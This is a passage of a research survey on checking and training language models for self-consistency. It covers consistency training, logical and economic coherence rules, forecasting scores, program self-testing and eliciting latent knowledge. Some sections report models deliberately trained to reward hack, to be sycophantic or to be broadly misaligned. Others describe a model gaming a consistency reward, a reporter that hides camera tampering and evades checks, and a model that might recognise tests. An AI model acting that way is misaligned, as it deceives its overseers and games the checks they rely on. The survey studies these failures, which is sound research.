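Coherence in this sense can conflict with accuracy, even in the sauce example. The coherent pair of answers, "mayonnaise" to both questions, is more likely to be entirely right than "mustard" and "ketchup", but it gets fewer answers right on average. Each "mayonnaise" answer has a 30% chance of being right, compared with 35% for each of the other two.

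In an experiment on maths problems, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model repeatedly revised its answers in light of its answers to other problems. Its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. Individual runs peaked at 45.9% on average, typically around the 20th round, but finding the peak requires an answer key. Meta reports a score of 44.4% for the same model under different conditions, so the method may mostly have recovered an ability that the initial prompt failed to draw out.

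Coherence can also reveal errors that a judge misses when it considers one answer at a time. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write honest solutions to hard maths problems, along with deliberately wrong but convincing ones. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters assigned higher probability to the deceptive solutions when it scored each one separately. But related honest solutions made one another more predictable than deceptive ones did. GPT-5 was directly instructed to deceive, so it is unclear whether the same signal would expose a model trained to deceive.

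One objection is that a conspiracy theory can be coherent too. Qiu and colleagues reply that most such theories conflict with what a model learned in pretraining, which makes them less probable as a whole. This reply works for claims that most of the training text contradicts, but it is weaker for errors that most of the text repeats, because those errors belong to the most predictable set of answers. Qiu and colleagues' theory can also accommodate the failures that Wen, Canavan and their colleagues found. Pretraining gives a model no basis for predicting that good poems mention the sun, but it includes enough political writing for the model to predict one liberal answer from another.

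## Training models to agree with themselves

Consistency training changes a model so that its answers fit together, without labels that mark which answers are correct. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) make the general case for it in *Position*. Standard training scores each answer separately, by comparing it with a reference answer or giving it a reward, so it misses faults that appear only when answers are compared. One such fault is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. For example, a model might call a poem moving when the user claims to have written it, and call the same poem clumsy when the user says a rival did. Either verdict could be reasonable on its own.

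### The self-consistency objective

Pres and colleagues define a function φ that takes a set of related questions and the model's answers. It equals −1 if the questions stand in relation R but the answers do not stand in relation S, and 0 otherwise. Training tries to raise the average of

φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ),

where yᵢ is the model's answer to question xᵢ.

In their factual example, a model learns from an edit that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan, which is false. It should then reject statements that contradict this. Their rule requires opposite verdicts on any two contradictory statements. This is too strict in general because both statements can be false, so a safer rule would only forbid accepting both. For example, Meiji died in 1912, so a model should reject both "Meiji died in 1890" and "Meiji died in 1900".

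Suppose the model accepts the new statement 80% of the time and a contradictory one 50% of the time, and answers each question separately. It then accepts both 40% of the time, so the average of φ under the safer rule is −0.4. Pres and colleagues describe three ways to impose such a rule:

- **Hard constraint.** The model may never break the rule. Ordinary training can't easily enforce this, so in practice software discards contradictory answers when the model is in use.
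- **Penalty.** Training adds λ times the average of φ to the usual training score, where λ sets how much consistency matters. With λ = 2, the contradictions cost the model 0.8.
- **Projection.** Training moves the model towards the nearest set of answer probabilities that satisfies the rule. The usual method is to sample answers, discard the contradictory sets and fine-tune the model on the rest.

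In the example, projection would keep 60% of the pairs of answers. The model accepts the new statement in two-thirds of those pairs and the contradictory one in one-sixth. A model that learned these rates but still answered each question separately would accept both statements 11% of the time, so one round may not be enough. It would also accept the new statement less often than before, because the rule doesn't specify which answer to give up. To prevent this, a developer has to fix the new statement as true.

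### Consistent but useless answers

A model can avoid contradicting itself by never giving a definite answer. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that consistency training could make a model overcautious in this way. They recommend combining it with ordinary training that rewards helpful, specific answers, or limiting how far the model can drift from its original behaviour. The first remedy brings back reference answers or outside rewards, so consistency then supplements ground truth instead of replacing it.

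*CLARity* (2025) reports that when a program rewarded consistency by checking for fixed text patterns, a model learned to earn the reward by writing short answers in the format the program recognised. Its accuracy fell by 11.4%, and it hardly improved on tasks outside the training domain.

Pres and colleagues also consider the objection that someone still has to write the rules. They reply that checking whether two answers agree is easier than writing the right answer, and that language models can do much of the checking. They leave open how much useful flexibility a model would lose. A more speculative worry is that strong pressure to be consistent everywhere could lead a model to form a stable representation of itself, which might help it recognise tests and hide harmful aims. They think consistent models would be easier to audit, but want developers to keep testing for deception.

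### Consistency training on models that misbehave

Consistency training could also make a bad habit more reliable. To test this, Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, deliberately fine-tuned models to misbehave in one of four ways:

- **Reward hacking** means exploiting flaws in a task's scoring instead of doing the task. For example, a model may write code that simply returns the answers the tests expect.
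- **Emergent misalignment** is harmful behaviour that spreads from narrow training to unrelated topics. Here, the narrow training was on risky financial advice.
- **Sycophancy** here means confirming a user's wrong answer to a maths problem, such as that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8.
- **Spurious correlation** means relying on an irrelevant clue. The models learned to rate restaurant reviews as positive if they mentioned "ambiance".

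For each misbehaviour, the researchers fine-tuned five models with 7 to 20 billion parameters five times each, and two models with 70 billion parameters once each. They then applied seven kinds of consistency training to the resulting 108 models. The table shows the share of runs in which the misbehaviour became less common, so 50% means no overall tendency.

| Method | What the model learns to reproduce | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
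|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | The most probable of three sampled answers | 41% | 50% | 33% | 15% |
| Diverse decoding | The best of three answers generated in different ways, as ranked by another model | 74% | 43% | 64% | 42% |
| Multi-view consistency | Answers that stay the same in a different format | 41% | 76% | 37% | 22% |
| Self-refinement | Its own revision of a draft | 74% | 78% | 52% | 22% |
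| Self-rewarding | Its answer, with its own score attached | 37% | 70% | 63% | 26% |
| Bias-augmented training | Its answer to the same prompt without a misleading cue | 95% | 95% | 70% | 35% |
| Activation training | Its internal numbers for the prompt without the cue | 100% | 95% | 30% | 10% |
| All seven | | 63% | 72% | 50% | 25% |

Consistency training usually reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment but increased sycophancy. However, the reward hacking result depends heavily on the last two methods. Under the other five, reward hacking fell in only 72 of 135 runs (53%).

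The last two methods may also have damaged the models. Models trained with them averaged 26–28% on MMLU, compared with about 52% for the other methods and 25% for guessing. Such damage could also leave a model unable to cheat. The paper's breakdown by base model conflicts with these averages, so the extent of the damage is unclear.

The results also varied with the starting model. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 percentage points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, but hardly changed in the version trained to follow instructions. Earlier studies had found that bias-augmented and activation training reduce sycophancy. Africa and Mani point out that both methods train a model to copy its own behaviour on plain prompts, and their models were already sycophantic on those prompts. In the 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking increased in all ten runs, by an average of 23 points, while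 emergent misalignment decreased in all ten. These runs are too few to establish an effect of model size, but they are a good reason not to assume that results from small models apply to large ones.

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens behaviour that varies from sample to sample and strengthens behaviour that stays the same. Reward hacking takes many forms, whereas sycophantic answers tend to follow one template of agreement and praise. They found that the training answers written by a small and a large model differed about ten times more for reward hacking than for sycophancy. This evidence is indirect because it compares two models instead of repeated answers from one.

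### When choosing the best answer makes a model worse

Several of these methods sample a few answers, score them and train the model on the highest-scoring one. Africa and Mani prove that this selection can increase misbehaviour. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s is misbehaviour. If η never falls as s rises, the highest-scoring of k answers is at least as likely to be misbehaviour as a random answer, and a larger k can't make it less likely. If η never rises with s, it is at most as likely to be misbehaviour as a random answer, and a larger k can't make it more likely.

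For example, suppose half of a model's answers get a high score, and 60% of these are sycophantic, compared with 20% of the low-scoring answers. A random answer is sycophantic 40% of the time. The highest-scoring of three random answers has a high score unless all three are low, which happens one time in eight. It is therefore sycophantic 55% of the time (⅞ × 60% + ⅛ × 20%). If the 60% and 20% were swapped, selection would reduce the rate from 40% to 25%.

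However, selection doesn't seem to explain most of the results. In most tests, the rate of misbehaviour differed by less than 10 percentage points between high- and low-scoring answers. When the researchers trained one Llama model on a single unselected answer per prompt, reward hacking fell about as much as when they selected from up to 16. In another experiment, they trained models on answers built from the most probable token at each step, again with no selection. Reward hacking fell in 70% of these runs and emergent misalignment in 80%.

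Africa and Mani conclude that most of the effect comes from training on answers the model wrote itself. The model could learn from these answers because they were not a fair sample of its output. A model should learn almost nothing from a large, fair sample of its own answers. If a model cheats in many different ways, each of them rare, its most probable answer may be an honest one, and training on that answer makes all the ways of cheating less likely. The researchers leave the full explanation open.

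They do think selection contributes to sycophancy. Without selection, sycophancy fell by 0.7 points on average, but it rose by 4 to 8 points under four of the five methods that generate new answers. This evidence is weaker because, even without selection, sycophancy fell in only 30% of runs, and most direct comparisons between methods were not statistically significant.

### Logical rules as the training target

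Deductive closure training uses a model's ability to recognise what follows from a statement. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, applied it to Llama-2-7B, now an old model, in three steps:

1. The model writes some statements, along with others that they imply or contradict.
2. It estimates the probability that each is true, and a program finds the most probable set of verdicts that contains no contradiction.
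3. Fine-tuning teaches the model these verdicts.

Suppose the model gives "Meiji was the last Japanese emperor" a 60% chance of being true, and "Meiji's son became emperor" a 90% chance. Accepting only the first scores 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and accepting only the second scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the program correctly rejects the first. If the model had been confident about the wrong statement, the same procedure would have spread the error.

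Akyürek and colleagues prove that a simplified version of the method improves accuracy under certain conditions. For example, accuracy improves if at least 80% of the model's starting statements are correct and putting a correct one in the prompt makes the right answer to a related question at least 1.25 times as likely on average. The gain from correct statements then outweighs the harm from wrong ones.

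In their experiment, the model's accuracy at judging factual claims rose from 71.7% to 83.5%, with no correct labels except in a few prompt examples. But accuracy reached 80.0%, not significantly lower, when the model trained only on verdicts about its starting statements, without implications or contradictions. As in Africa and Mani's study, much of the effect came from training on the model's own output. When the model did generate related statements, accuracy was only 77.5% without the consistency check, so the check still helped.

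In the more recent *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had models judge whether conversations broke any of 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's guidelines for its models. A conversation that breaks one rule breaks the set, but the models often found a violation when they saw one rule at a time and none when they saw all 57. The researchers trained Gemma-4-31B to make its overall verdict match its separate verdicts, and the share of inconsistent judgments on new conversations fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The trained model still used all three possible verdicts (yes, no and unsure), so it had not become more consistent by always giving the same one.

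Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they could equally have trained the separate verdicts to match the overall one. The logical rule permits either, and they had no correct verdicts to guide the choice. Their choice could make the judge less accurate. If the judge wrongly reports a violation of each rule 2% of the time, independently, 57 separate questions will produce at least one false alarm 68% of the time. Training would then teach the judge to repeat those false alarms in its overall verdict.

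### Training on revealed preferences

Economists infer preferences from purchases, and the rule that these preferences must not form cycles can also serve as a training target. Andrews proposes penalising a model by the smallest percentage cut in all its budgets that would break every cycle in its choices. In the money pump example, the shopper paid 9 for basket 2 when basket 3 cost 8. Cutting that budget by more than one-ninth (about 11%) would leave less than 8, making basket 3 unaffordable, so the purchase would no longer imply a preference for basket 2 over basket 3. Andrews reports no training experiments and stresses that a model with no cycles could still have terrible preferences.

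In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) used simulated data instead of a penalty. They fine-tuned Chronos-2, an Amazon model that forecasts series of numbers rather than text, on the choices of simulated consumers who never broke the rule. They had it predict the choices of 154 real people in an investment experiment. Its average error fell by 31% for the next choice and by 17–18% over longer periods, although only 20 of the 154 people had followed the rule throughout. In a test on ten future choices, the predictions got worse for 33 people.

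The improvement may not come from the rule itself, because the simulated consumers also spent exactly their budget and bought fewer units of a good when its price was high. The original model may not have learned either pattern. Training another copy on simulated consumers who kept to their budgets but chose at random would separate these effects. Aguiar and Kashaev also did not test whether the model's own predictions satisfied the rule.

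### Whether the gains carry over

Pres and colleagues hope that training on some consistency rules will make models respect others, just as training on some instructions helps models follow new ones. So far, the gains have transferred only partly, even between versions of one rule. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, used four methods to train two small models to ignore hints such as "I believe the answer is B". All four reduced the effect of wrong hints of this kind but usually worked less well on five other kinds, such as an answer planted earlier in the conversation. Most of the methods also became much less effective when the hint came after the answer options, because training had always put it before the question.

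The training seems to weaken the hint's effect without removing the mechanism behind it. Gupta and colleagues had identified attention heads through which hints affect the answer. After training, resetting these heads to the values they take without a hint corrected 60–91% of the remaining errors, while resetting random heads corrected at most 12%.

Correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones. This follows from the rule, since a model that gives the same answer with and without a hint can't benefit from a correct one, but Gupta and colleagues consider it a shortcoming. Whether it is desirable depends on how often the user is right. In the training data, 80% of the hints were wrong, whereas a doctor's suggestion about a diagnosis would usually deserve some weight.

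None of these experiments tests whether training on one logical rule improves another, such as whether training on negation makes preferences more transitive. Repairing negation with ArbitrageForecaster made other contradictions worse, which suggests that such improvement can't be assumed, although that method adjusted the model's answers without training it. The clearest gains on rules that training didn't target came from training with correct answers, as in the forecasting study by Chandak and colleagues.

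## What passing a consistency check proves

Training can make a model pass more consistency checks without making its answers more accurate, because passing a check proves only that the answers could all be true together.

### Counting the consistent answers

Suppose someone asks a model whether a shop opens on Saturdays (A), whether it opens on Sundays (B), and whether it opens on both days (A and B). Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible sets of answers, and four of these are consistent:

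| A | B | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | No |
| No | No | No |

Only one row describes the real shop, and logic can't show which one. More questions don't help. Adding "A or B" raises the number of possible sets of answers to 16, but still only four are consistent. A and B can form 16 logically different statements, so a tester who asked about all of them could receive 65,536 different sets of answers, of which exactly four would pass.

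A model that guessed would almost never pass such a test, so passing is good evidence that a model isn't guessing. But each of the four consistent sets describes a way the shop could be, so logic alone can't rule any of them out. With 20 unrelated facts instead of two, there would be more than a million consistent sets.

Mathematics is an exception, because only one set of answers is possible. A model that labels 91 as prime contradicts itself if it also gives 91 as the answer to 7 × 13, so enough checks could in principle establish which answers are correct. A check can also exclude possibilities if the tester adds a fact about the world, but this supplies some ground truth. For example, if the tester adds that the law forbids Sunday opening, only two rows remain.

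### Coherent forecasters who are wrong

Checking probabilities for consistency proves just as little about whether they are accurate. A forecaster might pass by answering 50% to every question, or by being certain of a single false story. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of someone who is sure that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

| Check | Always 50% | Certain of one false story |
|---|---|---|
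| An event and its negation sum to 100% | Pass | Pass |
| Two wordings get the same probability | Pass | Pass |
| Three outcomes, exactly one of which will happen, sum to 100% | Fail (150%) | Pass |
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | Fail | Pass |

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) describes answering 50% to everything as coherent. That is true for an event and its negation, but with three outcomes a trader can guarantee a profit of one-sixth of the amount staked. The forecaster can still pass every check without learning anything, by drawing up a fixed list of possible outcomes, giving each the same probability and adding up those probabilities as needed.

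The dogmatist also passes every check, because a complete story is a possible world. But the two forecasters differ greatly in accuracy. On an event and its negation, the first forecaster's squared errors always add up to 0.5, while the dogmatist's add up to 2 whenever the story is wrong about the event.

### Incoherent forecasts can always be improved

Coherence does guarantee something about accuracy. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved a theorem in two parts:

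- For every incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast gets a better total score whatever happens.
- No coherent forecast has a rival that does at least as well whatever happens.

The total score is the sum of the scores for the separate questions, and the scoring rule must be continuous and proper. A rule is proper if forecasters can expect the best score only by stating what they believe. Squared error is proper. Someone who believes that an event has a 60% chance expects a squared error of 0.24 after saying 60%, and 0.2425 after saying 65%. If the penalty were the distance from the outcome instead, saying 65% would lower the expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47, so the forecaster would have a reason to exaggerate.

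Suppose a forecaster gives both an event and its negation a probability of 0.6. The table compares the total squared error with that of two coherent forecasts:

| Event, negation | Error if the event happens | Error if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 1.62 | 0.02 |

The second forecast beats the first whether or not the event happens. The third is also coherent, but it does far worse than the first if the event happens. A coherent forecast beats the first in both cases only if it gives the event a probability between about 49% and 51%.

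Plotting the two probabilities as a point on a graph explains the result. The two possible outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent forecasts form the straight line between them. The total squared error is the squared distance from the forecast to the actual outcome. Moving from (0.6, 0.6) to the nearest point on the line, (0.5, 0.5), brings the forecast closer to both possible outcomes. By Pythagoras's theorem, the error falls by the square of the distance moved, which is 0.02. For other proper scoring rules, Predd and colleagues use a more general measure of distance.

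The guaranteed gain is therefore small when the contradiction is small. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer one coherent forecast to another. No rival does better than even the dogmatist in every case, because the dogmatist's story could have been true. An incoherent forecaster can be much more accurate than a coherent one. If it rains, someone who gave rain a 90% chance and no rain a 20% chance has a total squared error of 0.05, compared with 2 for someone who was certain it would stay dry.

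A lower squared error does not always mean more correct answers. Dragonevskiy took a small model's probabilities for 412 statements and moved them to the nearest coherent values. Accuracy rose from 53% to 61% on pairs linked by negation, but fell from 50% to 47% on pairs of paraphrases. Suppose a model gives a true statement a 60% chance in one wording and 10% in another. Averaging them to 35% reduces the total squared error from 0.97 to about 0.85, but makes both answers wrong instead of one.

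### What random tests of a program can prove

In one area of computer science, random consistency checks can prove that a program is nearly correct. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld devised a test for programs that compute linear functions, which satisfy

f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y).

In the simplest version, each input is a string of 0s and 1s, the output is a single 0 or 1, and 1 + 1 counts as 0. The tester picks x and y at random and checks the equation. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare prove that if a program differs from every linear function on at least a fraction δ of inputs, each check fails with probability at least the smaller of δ/2 and 2/9. A program that differs from every linear function on at least 10% of inputs therefore has at most a 0.6% chance of passing 100 checks.

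Passing many rounds is strong evidence that the program is close to some linear function, but that function may be the wrong one. For strings of two digits, there are four linear functions: always 0, the first digit, the second digit, and the sum of the two. A program that should compute the sum but always returns 0 passes every round.

Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld solve this with a second test. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, explains it for programs that compute remainders, such as the remainder after division by 10, which is a number's last digit. A faulty program that returns the last digit of double the correct answer passes the linearity test. The second test checks that adding 1 to the input raises the output by 1, or returns it to 0 if it was 9. The faulty program fails because its output rises by 2.

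A program that passes both tests often enough is almost certainly right on most inputs. The second test relies on a small piece of ground truth, namely how much the answer changes when the input rises by 1. The linearity rule extends that one fact to almost every input.

The same rule can correct the remaining errors. To find the remainder of x, software splits x into two random numbers that add up to it, runs the program on both and adds the answers. If the program is wrong on a fifth of inputs, each attempt fails at most two-fifths of the time, so the most common result of many attempts is almost certainly right.

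The proof requires a tester who can draw every input with equal probability, and the correction requires inputs that can be split into random parts. Most questions for language models don't meet these requirements. For example, there is no way to split "Is Paris in France?" into two random questions whose answers add up to the right answer.

Random testing also misses rare errors. A program that is wrong on one input in 10,000 has at least a 74% chance of passing 1,000 rounds. A fairly high pass rate can mislead even when errors are common. The MIT notes describe a function that rounds numbers from 0 to 8 to the nearest multiple of three, with 8 followed by 0 as on a clock. It passes 78% of rounds, but no linear function matches it on more than a third of inputs.

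### When agreement is evidence

A tester could instead compare the program with another one written for the same job. Warmbrand warns that this is unreliable, because whoever writes the second program may well repeat a mistake from the first.

Philosophers have analysed the same problem with witnesses. Bovens and Hartmann, and separately Olsson, examined when agreement among witnesses makes a story more likely to be true. It does so only if the witnesses are independent and each is at least somewhat reliable.

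Suppose one of ten suspects committed a crime, and each is equally likely to be guilty. A witness names the right person 30% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. If this witness names Smith, there is a 30% chance that Smith did it. If a second, equally reliable witness independently names Smith, the chance rises to 62%. If the second witness merely copies the first, it stays at 30%. If both witnesses guess at random, the chance that Smith did it is still 10%, even when they both name him.

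One model's answers may be somewhat reliable, but they are rarely independent. For example, GPT-OSS-120B nearly always gave the same forecast when Andrews and Sarkar repeated a question. Repeating a question is closer to asking one witness several times than asking several witnesses. Paraphrasing it has the same weakness, because a model that has learned a common misconception is likely to repeat it in every wording.

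Agreement is more informative when the answers come from different sources or methods. For example, a model might recall the year of someone's birth in one session and calculate it from their age at death in another. Similarly, if a model learned a fact and its reverse from unrelated texts and stores them separately, its answers about them are partly independent. A model that derives both answers from one stored fact is more reliably consistent, but its consistency is weaker evidence of truth because the answers will agree even if the fact is wrong.

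Consistency training can make agreement weaker evidence of truth. A model trained to match its own answers will tend to agree with itself whether or not those answers are true, like witnesses who have rehearsed a story together. Comparing models from different companies helps somewhat, but the models learn from much of the same text.

### A system that reports what people would believe

False answers can also be consistent because they follow from a consistent picture of the world. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera in the vault will show. Another part, the reporter, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can train the reporter only on cases they understand, and two very different reporters would do equally well:

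- The **direct translator** answers from what the predictor represents about the vault.
- The **human simulator** works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

When a thief fools the camera, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

Christiano and colleagues consider whether consistency checks could expose the human simulator. Suppose the system takes an action that looks harmless to people, but the predictor has learned that it leads to camera tampering 49% of the time. The vault's defences actually stop the thief another 1% of the time. The diamond therefore looks safe in about half of cases, and in nearly all of those the cameras have been tampered with.

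People who thought tampering and a successful defence equally unlikely would find them equally plausible as explanations of the video. The human simulator therefore reports tampering in 25% of cases and a successful defence in 25%, but both in only 0.5%. If the two were unrelated, it would report both in about 6% of cases. Nothing in the vault makes one less likely when the other happens, so the pattern suggests that the reporter is explaining the video instead of describing the vault.

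However, a more sophisticated reporter could look for such patterns and adjust its answers to hide them, while still matching the video. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some such strategy always exists, because otherwise consistency checks alone would determine the truth. People choose between consistent stories partly by other standards, such as whether an explanation is simple and has worked before.

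They also argue that looking consistent could take less computation than being honest. The computation needed to look consistent depends mostly on how complicated people's beliefs are, whereas honesty requires direct translation, which may become harder as the predictor grows. They consider this argument far from conclusive, and think some check might still make honesty the easier strategy.

*ELK prize results* describes a similar problem with a proposal to reward reporters for giving more varied answers. A reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any possible world that fits the video. Farquhar and colleagues rely on the same kind of freedom in their proof that useless probes can satisfy a consistency loss perfectly.

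Christiano and colleagues suggest investigating why a reporter is consistent, an approach they find promising but still vague. The direct translator's answers are consistent because the predictor's model of the vault is, whereas the human simulator's are consistent because it searches for a story that fits together. Telling the two apart requires examining the system's internal workings as well as its answers.

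### Representation theorems and bounded Dutch books

Two proposals from 2026 use consistency to establish something narrower than truth. Andrews bases evaluation on representation theorems, which state that behaviour follows certain rules if and only if some well-defined objective or set of beliefs could explain it. De Finetti's theorem covers probabilities, and Afriat's theorem covers purchases, which follow a rule against preference cycles if and only if a single scale of values could explain them all.

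As with the search for Dutch books, a model that passes the complete test can't fail any other test of the same answers against the same standard. But this guarantee covers only the answers collected. Andrews cites a study by Chen, Liu, Shan and Zhong (2023) in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods. On average, cutting its budgets by less than 0.3% would have removed every cycle in its choices, and it was more consistent than people in similar experiments. Yet GPT-3.5 strongly violated more than half of the negation checks in the study by Fluri and colleagues.

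A theorem by Echenique and Saito provides a way to test beliefs and preferences together. A model might state coherent probabilities and have a clear ranking of outcomes, but not use those probabilities when it places bets. In the test, the model can buy tickets that pay out in different circumstances, and the tester checks whether one set of probabilities and one way of valuing money could explain all its purchases. Andrews found no published test of this kind on a language model. The standard is also debatable, because it rules out preferring known risks to unknown ones, which some people consider sensible.

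Dragonevskiy goes further and defines understanding by the absence of Dutch books. A model understands a set of words to degree (k, ε) if no trader limited to k related statements can guarantee a profit above ε per unit staked. k is limited because checking every combination quickly becomes infeasible. The trader can use negations and paraphrases when k = 2, and also chains of comparisons when k = 3, such as three mountains ranked by height.

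The definition gives a separate result for each word or relation. The typical guaranteed profit for Qwen2.5-7B was zero on statements about capital cities, 0.43 on statements about which of two mountains is higher, and 0.48 on statements about which of two rivers is longer. The maximum for a pair of statements is 0.5.

This seems too generous as a definition of understanding. A model that gave every statement and its negation a 50% chance would count as understanding "not" perfectly. Unwarranted certainty can also produce a good result. Across the main tests, Qwen2.5-7B's median profit was only 0.0001, but its probabilities were close to 0% or 100% almost everywhere, while SmolLM3-3B was much more confident about real things than invented ones. Dragonevskiy acknowledges that always answering 50% conveys no information, and that someone with a coherent belief in a flat Earth would pass.

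Both kinds of consistency without accuracy have appeared in training. Dragonevskiy trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to answer factual questions, penalising it for any profit a trader could guarantee by betting against its probabilities. Two of the four runs became consistent but lost accuracy. In one form of collapse, every probability moved to 50%. In the other, the probabilities were extreme and consistent with one another but unrelated to the truth.

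Dragonevskiy then added a penalty for squared error on statements with known answers. Eight of ten new runs remained stable, and the typical profit from negations was 0.0015, compared with 0.282 after training on facts alone. Accuracy on new facts was about the same, at 84.8% and 83.2%. The penalty may not fully explain these results. For the new runs, Dragonevskiy also kept whichever version of the model did best on a separate set of questions, judged partly by known answers.

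Without the trader, the known answers reduced contradictions between statements and their negations, but not between different formats of the same question. Across formats, the average profit was 0.137 with the known answers alone and 0.041 with both the known answers and the trader.
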